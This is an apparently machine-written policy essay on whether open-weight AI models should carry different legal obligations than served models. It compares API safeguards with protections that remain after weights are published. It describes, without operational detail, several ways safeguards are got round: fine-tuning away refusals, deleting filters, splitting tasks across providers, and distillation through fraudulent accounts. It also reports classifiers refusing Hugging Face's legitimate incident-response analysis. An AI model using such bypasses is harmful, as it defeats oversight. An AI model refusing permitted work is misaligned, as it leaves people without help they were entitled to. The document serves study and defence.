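# Should open-weight AI models face different legal obligations from models served through monitored interfaces?

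## What changes when a developer publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, publish the weights of their flagship models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a customer cannot run Claude Opus or GPT-5.5 on its own hardware and has to send each request to a vendor's computers. Such models are called served models, and people use them through an app or a programming interface (API). The app or API is a monitored interface if the provider can check, log, limit and cut off what people do there.

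People disagree about whether the law should treat open-weight models differently from models served through monitored interfaces. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes two opposing answers. Some open-weight models could face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or they could receive special exemptions, for instance from reporting duties. Both approaches have some justification, because a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its means of stopping misuse, but also gives researchers, small firms and people in poorer countries a model they could not have built, on terms it cannot later withdraw.

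### What is in the file

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four components of a model. The architecture is code that specifies the types of layers and how they connect. The weights are the values that this structure uses to turn an input into an output. Training code adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and inference code loads the finished weights and runs the model. Someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need the training code and can write new inference code. But nobody can reproduce the weights cheaply, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

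Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the download at 1.56 terabytes, so the whole model fits on one external hard drive.

Kimi K3's weights are easy to store, but running the model takes a great deal of fast memory. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model's layers. Kimi K3 uses only about 50 billion of its weights for any one token, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026). The selection changes from token to token, however, so the operator needs to keep all the weights in fast memory. The chip maker AMD describes a setup with eight of its processors, each with 288 gibibytes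 of memory, while Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors. Many other open-weight models are far smaller and need much less memory.

### What possession allows

Anyone who has the weights can examine them directly, which some research on how models work internally requires and a text-only API does not allow. They can also run the model without an internet connection, so that medical records or company secrets never leave the building. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) lists privacy among the reasons organisations run models themselves, along with the worry that a vendor will change its prices or quotas or withdraw the service.

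Publishing a model's weights also lets users fine-tune it, or train the finished model further, on their own machines. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training and can serve almost any purpose. A hospital might use it to improve medical note-taking, or a university to add a minority language. It can also add harmful skills or remove safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from being used to cause harm. Some providers offer fine-tuning through an API, and Seger and colleagues point out that these providers can inspect the training examples, whereas nobody else sees the examples when users fine-tune a model on their own machines.

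Finally, the holder can copy the weights and pass them on, altered or not. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 grants the right to copy, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model, with some conditions for large businesses. A large share of the models in circulation are altered versions. Hugging Face (2026), whose website is where developers usually publish weights, counted more than two million public models in 2025 and found that its users were increasingly making their own variants.

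### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone wants software that will encrypt a hospital's files and hold them for ransom, and asks a model to write it.

A user of a served model usually needs an account, and the provider can ask for a name, a payment card or proof of identity. Each request goes to the provider's machines, where a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into harmless and suspicious, can block it before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it because its developer trained it to. If the model complies, another classifier can check the answer and withhold it. The provider can record the exchange under the user's account, and an analyst who notices a run of similar requests can connect them. The provider can then restrict or close the account, and it can change the filters for every user at once after seeing how this user got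 around them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists customer checks, misuse monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies as measures a developer can take because it controls the API. Bengio and colleagues report that determined attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, but these attackers have to get past several safeguards and may leave evidence of their attempts.

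If the sender downloads an open-weight model instead, the request runs on the sender's own computer, so the developer receives no record of it and has no account to close. The hosting website may require a login, but the sender can probably find a copy elsewhere. Any filter supplied with the model is ordinary code on that computer, and the sender may be able to remove it. Seger and colleagues cite Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could remove by deleting a single line. Trained refusal is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken it, and someone else may already have done this and posted the result. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the sender has every reason to keep the old one. The remaining safeguards are those that could have caught the sender without a model, such as the hospital's own defences and the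 police.

### The range between closed and open

Developers have more than these two choices. The usual classification comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* by Solaiman (2023), who worked at Hugging Face. The paper sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, follows the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Solaiman treated gating, where the developer selects who gets access, as a separate decision that can be combined with several of the levels. Solaiman was concerned with a trade-off in which openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but harder to control, while closedness leaves power with a few rich companies.

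Later the same year, Seger and colleagues used the gradient to argue that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to release openly, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to get the benefits of openness. This was a forecast, and they wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks.

The arrangements that matter most for legal duties are these:

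| Arrangement | What users can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted users | Send requests, once approved | Choose the users, watch them, cut them off | First stage of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 |
| Public interface | Send requests through an app or API | Filter, log, limit, close accounts | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train their own version on the provider's machines | All of that, and inspect the training data | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
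| Gated download | Take the file, once approved | Choose the recipients | Meta's first LLaMA |
| Published weights | Take the file, run it, change it | Set licence terms, offer updates | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 |
| Fully open source | The same, with training code and data and no limits on use | Offer updates | GPT-J |

The ability to audit a model may change gradually from one release option to the next, as the word "gradient" suggests. But a developer's control over misuse seems to drop sharply between hosted fine-tuning and gated download, because downloading gives users their own copy of the weights. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them publicly.

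By comparison, going from published weights to fully open source has little effect on misuse, but it matters more for transparency. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code, which is why "open source" overstates what most releases offer. NVIDIA's listing for Kimi K3, for example, marks the training data as undisclosed. Licence terms restore little of the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

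### A step that goes one way

A company that serves a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot undo publication. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a served model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which deters casual misusers, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies.

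A developer who serves a model that would have been safe to publish can still publish it later, but one who publishes a model that proves dangerous cannot take it back. This is a good argument for serving first but a weaker one for never publishing, because delay also has drawbacks and permanence is part of what users want. A hospital that builds on downloaded weights, for example, knows that no vendor can take them away. Serving a model also does not fully secure its weights, since thieves could steal them, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

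Some developers already offer a model through an API before they publish its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, describes how Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Moonshot moved faster with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model reached the company's API on October 23, 2026, with a promise of full weights by November 4, and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) confirmed the release on November 5. Because Moonshot set the deadline in advance, the API stage was less of a test, and it is hard to know what the company would have done if it had found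 a serious problem in those twelve days. Moonshot did cut hacking data before it released the weights, a precaution that could not wait until afterwards, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who runs the largest models

Few people own eight data-centre processors, let alone 64, so many users of the largest open-weight models rent access from a hosting company instead of downloading the weights. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of the 29 providers they studied in late 2025 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Their data come from a single measurement service and do not describe the whole market, but they show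 how many separate companies can run the same weights.

A company that hosts an open-weight model could still block the ransomware request, because it can do nearly everything that the provider of a served model can: require an account, filter and log requests, and suspend users. But the developer no longer decides whether the host uses these controls. Li and colleagues note that hosts put different "safety wrappers" around the same model, and a user refused by one host can try another. Moonshot's licence requires hosts to sign a separate agreement once their group's revenue passes $20 million over twelve months, but its special conditions concern business terms and branding. The licence's only requirement on conduct is compliance with applicable law.

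The cost of hardware also limits how many people can misuse a very large model in private. Tse and colleagues think that for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, the risk of private misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and post the modified model for everyone else. Hosting companies and download sites are then the main places left where anyone can check users, so they are obvious targets for regulation alongside the developer.

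### Control, risk and compulsion

Drawing a legal conclusion from these facts requires answering three questions, and people who disagree about open weights are often answering different ones.

The provider of a served model can control misuse because it controls the systems the model runs on. Once a developer publishes the weights, that control is spread among many hosts, websites and users, none of whom can act for the others.

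Even if publishing a model's weights is irreversible, it isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can't do serious harm doesn't need to be controlled, and a more capable model may still add little risk if criminals already get the same help elsewhere.

No measurement alone can settle when the state may compel a developer, because that is a moral and legal question. Compulsion restricts people's liberty and deprives them of benefits, and most of those affected intend no harm. Even a small added risk might justify a light duty to test, but a large one might not justify a ban if a milder rule would be enough.

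A mandate is a legal obligation backed by a penalty. For AI developers, it could be a duty to test a model before release, report the results or later incidents to an authority, restrict access to approved users, or withhold the weights altogether. Seger and colleagues list licensing requirements, fines and liability law among the ways to enforce such duties. Unlike the others, liability law leaves the decision to the developer and makes the developer pay if harm follows.

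The same rule can also affect the two kinds of developer very differently. Providers of served models can already monitor use and cut off offenders, but developers who publish weights can do neither. A rule requiring every developer to do both would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights. Both kinds of developer can comply with a duty to test before release, but the tests would differ. Tse and colleagues hold that a developer planning to publish weights should also measure the worst its model can do after someone has deliberately fine-tuned it for harm.

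## How much misuse can a provider prevent when it serves the model itself?

A company that serves a model can apply controls against misuse at many points, from when a user opens an account to when the company retires the model. These controls can stop requests like the hospital ransomware one, and they make larger schemes slower and easier to trace. They have not stopped organised groups that use many accounts or several companies' models. Nobody knows how much misuse they prevent overall, because most of the published figures come from providers, who can count only the misuse they detect.

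### One model, two levels of access

A provider that serves its own model can give users different levels of access without changing the model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), describes the two as the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. People whose legitimate work runs into those safeguards can apply for Mythos.

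Someone who wants Mythos for security work first has to prove who they are. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe the work they do. Anthropic then grants one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users per organisation | Target for a decision |
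|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming software flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None set |

No tier allows extortion, so ransomware stays off limits even to the organisations with the widest access.

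Anthropic can learn from these checks who applied and what they have done before, but not what an approved user will want next year or who is actually using the account. It makes organisations replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Organisations in the two higher tiers must also run background checks on staff, although Anthropic accepts their own statement that they do this.

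The provider knows much less about everyone else. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users.

### Screening requests and answers

Once a user has access, classifiers check the user's requests and the model's responses. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It wants the classifiers to block the first group, ransomware and other malware, outright. It also wants them to block the second group, which covers break-in tests and writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Professionals do both every day, but the text of a request doesn't show whether the system's owner agreed. The third group includes searching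 for flaws that other tools could find anyway. Anthropic wants to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. It wants to allow all requests in the fourth group, which covers debugging, patching and investigating attacks. When a classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to a less capable model and notifies the user.

Harmful and harmless requests can look alike, so the provider has to trade off missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. The numbers are invented, but any screening for rare misuse runs into this problem.

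Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the classifier two months later. In Anthropic's own tests, the change cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a lab result or a symptom, but the classifier still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which ruled the model out for professional drug development.

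Anthropic said at the June launch that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average across all subjects. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer security interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, rather than from better accuracy.

Fable and Mythos share their weights, so the gap between their test scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Most users would hardly notice such a gap, but a penetration tester would, because the safeguards block the kind of work that makes up the whole job.

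It is harder to say how much real misuse the classifiers catch. Soon after Fable 5 came out, researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in routine coding. That figure applies only to this technique and doesn't estimate the share of all harmful requests that Fable blocks. The gap in Fable's safeguards also seems to have been minor, since every other model Anthropic tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code.

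The best evidence about undiscovered gaps in safeguards comes from testers who tried to find them and failed. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. According to Anthropic, government testers who had tried both the old and the new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is decent evidence that a universal jailbreak for Fable is hard to find. But testers have limited time, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

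### Usage patterns, bans and reports

A provider that keeps records can also look across weeks of activity and many accounts to catch schemes in which no single request looks suspicious. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for this purpose.

Some users reveal a lot about their operations through their requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that posted as invented Americans and Chinese immigrants. Its operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and code that logged in to several platforms automatically. They also had it polish their internal work reports, which discussed how they avoided discovery. An analyst who reads these requests together can learn how the group works, even though a request to polish a work report looks harmless on its own.

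However, detection can come too late to stop publication. The same report reproduces an AI-edited picture of a data centre that had already been posted on X by an account that was probably fake. OpenAI can't remove such a post because it is on another company's site.

A provider can ban accounts, but the people behind them can come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in October 2024 and a year later was again banning accounts that worked for it, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). By then the group was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced another ban, on accounts run by Russian operators who promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel.

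OpenAI also bans ordinary criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia, partly through an automated chatbot. In a case like this, the provider can read what the scammers asked for and what the model wrote. It can't see the victims' payments, which go through banks, so it can't easily tell how much money the victims lost before the ban.

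Providers can share what they know with people who have more power to act. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material and on requests from law enforcement. In June 2026 the company committed to notifying the US government when it identifies serious jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. The police can seize a suspect's computer and compare records from several companies, which no provider can do alone, but a provider can alert them only to cases it has noticed.

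The threat reports have the same limitation. A longer list of banned accounts may mean that misuse is growing or that OpenAI has become better at finding it, and readers can't tell from the list how many operations OpenAI missed. The reports do show that monitoring catches some offenders.

### Repair and withdrawal

The provider can also fix a safeguard after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the government issued its order on June 12, after officials learned of Amazon's bypass. When Fable returned on July 1, the new classifier applied to every user, including anyone who had relied on the bypass.

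A provider can fix only the gaps in its safeguards that it knows about. Anthropic now invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for disclosing security flaws. It is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others so that companies know which reports are urgent. The scale puts most weight on what an attacker gains over existing tools, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find a software flaw every scanner already detects would score zero.

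Withdrawing a model stops all use of it at once, both harmful and harmless. The June shutdown cut off Fable's users for almost three weeks, though most of them had presumably done nothing wrong. Even after a shutdown, users still have the code and instructions the model gave them.

### Where the controls run out

Some providers sell hosted fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's trained refusals. The provider can reject harmful training examples, but examples that look harmless may still have this effect. Classifiers separate from the model should be less affected, since the customer's training doesn't change them.

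Users can also divide a job among several services, so that each provider sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found this increasingly common. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video generator. A careful group could use a served model for the parts that look harmless and run an open-weight model on its own computers for the incriminating part, which no provider would log.

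Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is harder to prevent because each answer the copier collects may be harmless on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities this way. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), it reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

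Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of June 10, against operators it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Spread evenly, the exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. One such account could pass for an ordinary customer, so a provider would have to spot what thousands of them had in common.

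These allegations come from a competitor and describe traffic, not how much the Chinese models improved as a result. But if distillation works as well as Anthropic fears, an open-weight model can acquire a served model's abilities without its safeguards, and bans or classifiers on the original will not affect people who download the copy. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale. Anthropic has since blocked one well-known technique for new API accounts, but it initially left existing accounts unchanged.

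### What the controls cost users

Most people a provider monitors intend no harm, but they may have to hand over identity documents, and the provider may keep their prompts, which can contain trade secrets or medical details. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from Forrester, a consultancy that advises corporate customers, warned that governments might now be able to see what safety monitoring collects. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and by default leaves any human review to the customer. This partly addresses the concern for large companies, but individuals don't have the same option.

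Customers also depend on decisions they can't inspect. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a verified user's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 at first limited its help with AI research without telling users, a practice Anthropic then reversed.

False alarms harm security workers the most. Helton, a security researcher, described in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Claude's coding tool refused a request and directed him to the verification programme, which approved him a few days later. That delay is tolerable for planned work but far too long for someone in the middle of an attack.

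In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials named in the log from leaving its systems.

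The first disclosure did not name the models that refused, but Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to a later Hugging Face report, the models had "refused a large part of that work". Yet Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the uses of Fable 5 that it does not intend to block. By that standard, its safeguards failed a victim during an emergency.

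The attacking agents turned out to be running on OpenAI models, including one the company had not yet released. OpenAI had kept the weights private, but this did not protect Hugging Face, because controls on customers do little about harm that starts inside the provider.

One incident is limited evidence. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run a very large model, which many victims would lack, and it doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. It also wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to have it vetted and ready before an attack.

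## Which protections survive once the weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, any remaining protection must be in the weights or in the laws that bind the people who use them. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, Z.AI could not see or block the requests. That freedom helped Hugging Face, the victim of an attack, but an attacker with the same weights would have had it too.

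Keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is the protection that has held up best in tests. It has worked well for biology in small models, but the one published attempt to do something similar for hacking in a very large open-weight model had a much smaller effect.

| Protection | Does it need the developer's continued control? | What someone with the weights can do about it |
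|---|---|---|
| Account checks, logs, bans | Yes | Run the model privately |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | Leave them switched off |
| Trained refusal | No | Reverse it with a little fine-tuning |
| Tamper-resistant training | No | Reverse it with more fine-tuning |
| Filtered training data | No | Supply the missing information, or train the model on it at length |
| Removed modules | No | The same, as far as anyone has tested |
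| Licence terms | Partly, since someone has to enforce them | Ignore them |
| Marks that show a model's origin | No | Try to remove them, or keep the model private |

### Filters and refusals

A filter supplied with the weights is easy to switch off, but Casper and colleagues still consider one well worth publishing. A business that builds a customer chatbot on the model will usually leave the filter on.

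Labels on AI-generated text and pictures have the same weakness. Tse and colleagues point out that a provider can add a watermark or other label when it generates each answer, but people who run the model themselves can skip that step. They can also remove a label that the developer trained into the weights.

Trained refusal takes little work to reverse. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reports that ordinary refusals break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

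Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so reversing it takes far less training than teaching the subject from nothing. Earlier research by Jain and others described the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Some attacks don't even need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used such attacks in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* to raise the success rate of harmful requests against specially protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

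Versions of open-weight models with refusals already removed are common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that common, harmless datasets have this effect, so a hospital that trains a model on its medical notes may make it less cautious without noticing. Developers could remove the safeguards from a test copy to see how the model behaves without them, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers were doing this thoroughly.

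### Training a model to resist tampering

If fine-tuning can undo a safeguard, a developer might try to train the model so that fine-tuning works badly on dangerous subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues developed the best-known method for doing this, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

The developer starts by adding an ordinary safeguard, for example one that makes the model answer questions about biological weapons with nonsense. The developer then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover the lost knowledge. Instead of training the model to do well after this, as one normally would, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy still does badly. This repeats many times with different simulated attacks. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

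λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many of these attacks. L₁ is low when the attacked model remains useless for the dangerous subject, and L₂ is low when the original model still does well at everything else. The two λs set how much each aim counts. Without the L₂ term, the developer could get perfect resistance by replacing the weights with random numbers.

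Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps while preserving harmless abilities. They excluded attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, because such attackers could train their own model. That limit seems fair, since a safeguard is still useful if it makes tampering more expensive than the attacker's other options.

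The results did not hold up well when other researchers repeated the tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model and tested its knowledge of biology with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25%, which is what guessing would score on questions with four options. In the original paper, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%.

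Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The original results fell within the range of these runs. But for all three attacks, the best run scored above 60%, close to the score of the same model without any protection. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, so the best run is a better measure of security than the average.

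The first version of the protected model had apparently kept some of the knowledge, since it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the format of a normal chat. A second version fixed this but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, against 74.4% for the unprotected model, and 21.1% on a programming test, against 54.7%. The original paper had measured harmless abilities mainly with a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, where the drop was much smaller, from 65.7% to 55.0%.

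This is strong evidence against the two methods that Qi and colleagues examined (the other, RepNoise, failed in similar ways). It doesn't show that tamper-resistant training can never work, and they accept that such methods may still make attacks harder. They want developers to say exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, much as safes are rated. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

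Research from 2026 gives little reason to think the problem is close to being solved. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field, because each group of researchers picks its own attacks and measures. It offers a common set of tests, with nine attacks on 21 models. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as the training continues. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this burdensome.

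### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never teaching it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using all the text for some models and a filtered version for others.

Their filter had two steps. First, a program searched every document for technical terms taken from about 24,000 biology papers related to the dangerous subjects. More than 90% of documents passed this check. A small language model could then classify the rest by whether they were really about those subjects. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

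O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The models still resisted substantially, and the researchers report that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtered models also didn't regain any biological knowledge from fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same fine-tuning quickly broke circuit breaking, a competing safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

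The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities (general knowledge, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning). But the strict filter also removed many harmless documents, and none of these models was meant to compete with the best of its size. A small loss that doesn't show up on these tests could still matter to a biologist who uses a much more capable model every day.

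The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the likely cost at about $200. The experiment shows that filtering can withstand an attack at that price, but a well-funded group could spend far more. Each step would also cost more on a larger model, but nobody knows how the number of steps would change. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with scale.

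A simpler way around filtering is to give the model the missing facts, either by pasting in a document or by connecting it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and asked them with and without a summary of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, because they could still read and reason about the facts that filtering had removed.

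How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if a search tool can find the information, because a person could then find it without the model. That argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the hard part may be understanding and combining many papers. A capable model can help with that even if its training data contained none of them.

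Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using biology texts supplied to them, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Teaching models false biology, which the researchers expected to help, showed no clear benefit over filtering alone.

A provider that serves a filtered model can use the same weakness to help trusted users, by keeping the sensitive papers in a separate database that only they can connect to the model. A developer that publishes the weights cannot restrict access this way, because any user can build their own database.

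Filtering doesn't guarantee slow relearning either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures resistance by a "hitting time", the smallest number of fine-tuning steps after which a model's expected error on the attacker's material falls to a chosen level. Showing that the weights contain little information about the removed data doesn't prove that this number is large. The usual measure of such information describes the whole process of choosing data and training a model, with all its possible outcomes, so it can't establish anything definite about the single set of weights that a developer publishes. A developer who has filtered the data therefore still has to attack a test copy to learn how quickly the knowledge comes back.

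The results of filtering also differ by subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives durable protection when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has not done so for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. One study found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it is hard to tell why because developers publish so little about what they filter. Casper and colleagues left open whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

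### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI reported that its new model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, according to a summary of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company traced this to security material in the general data of a middle stage of training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

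It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program with the usual defences switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
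| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

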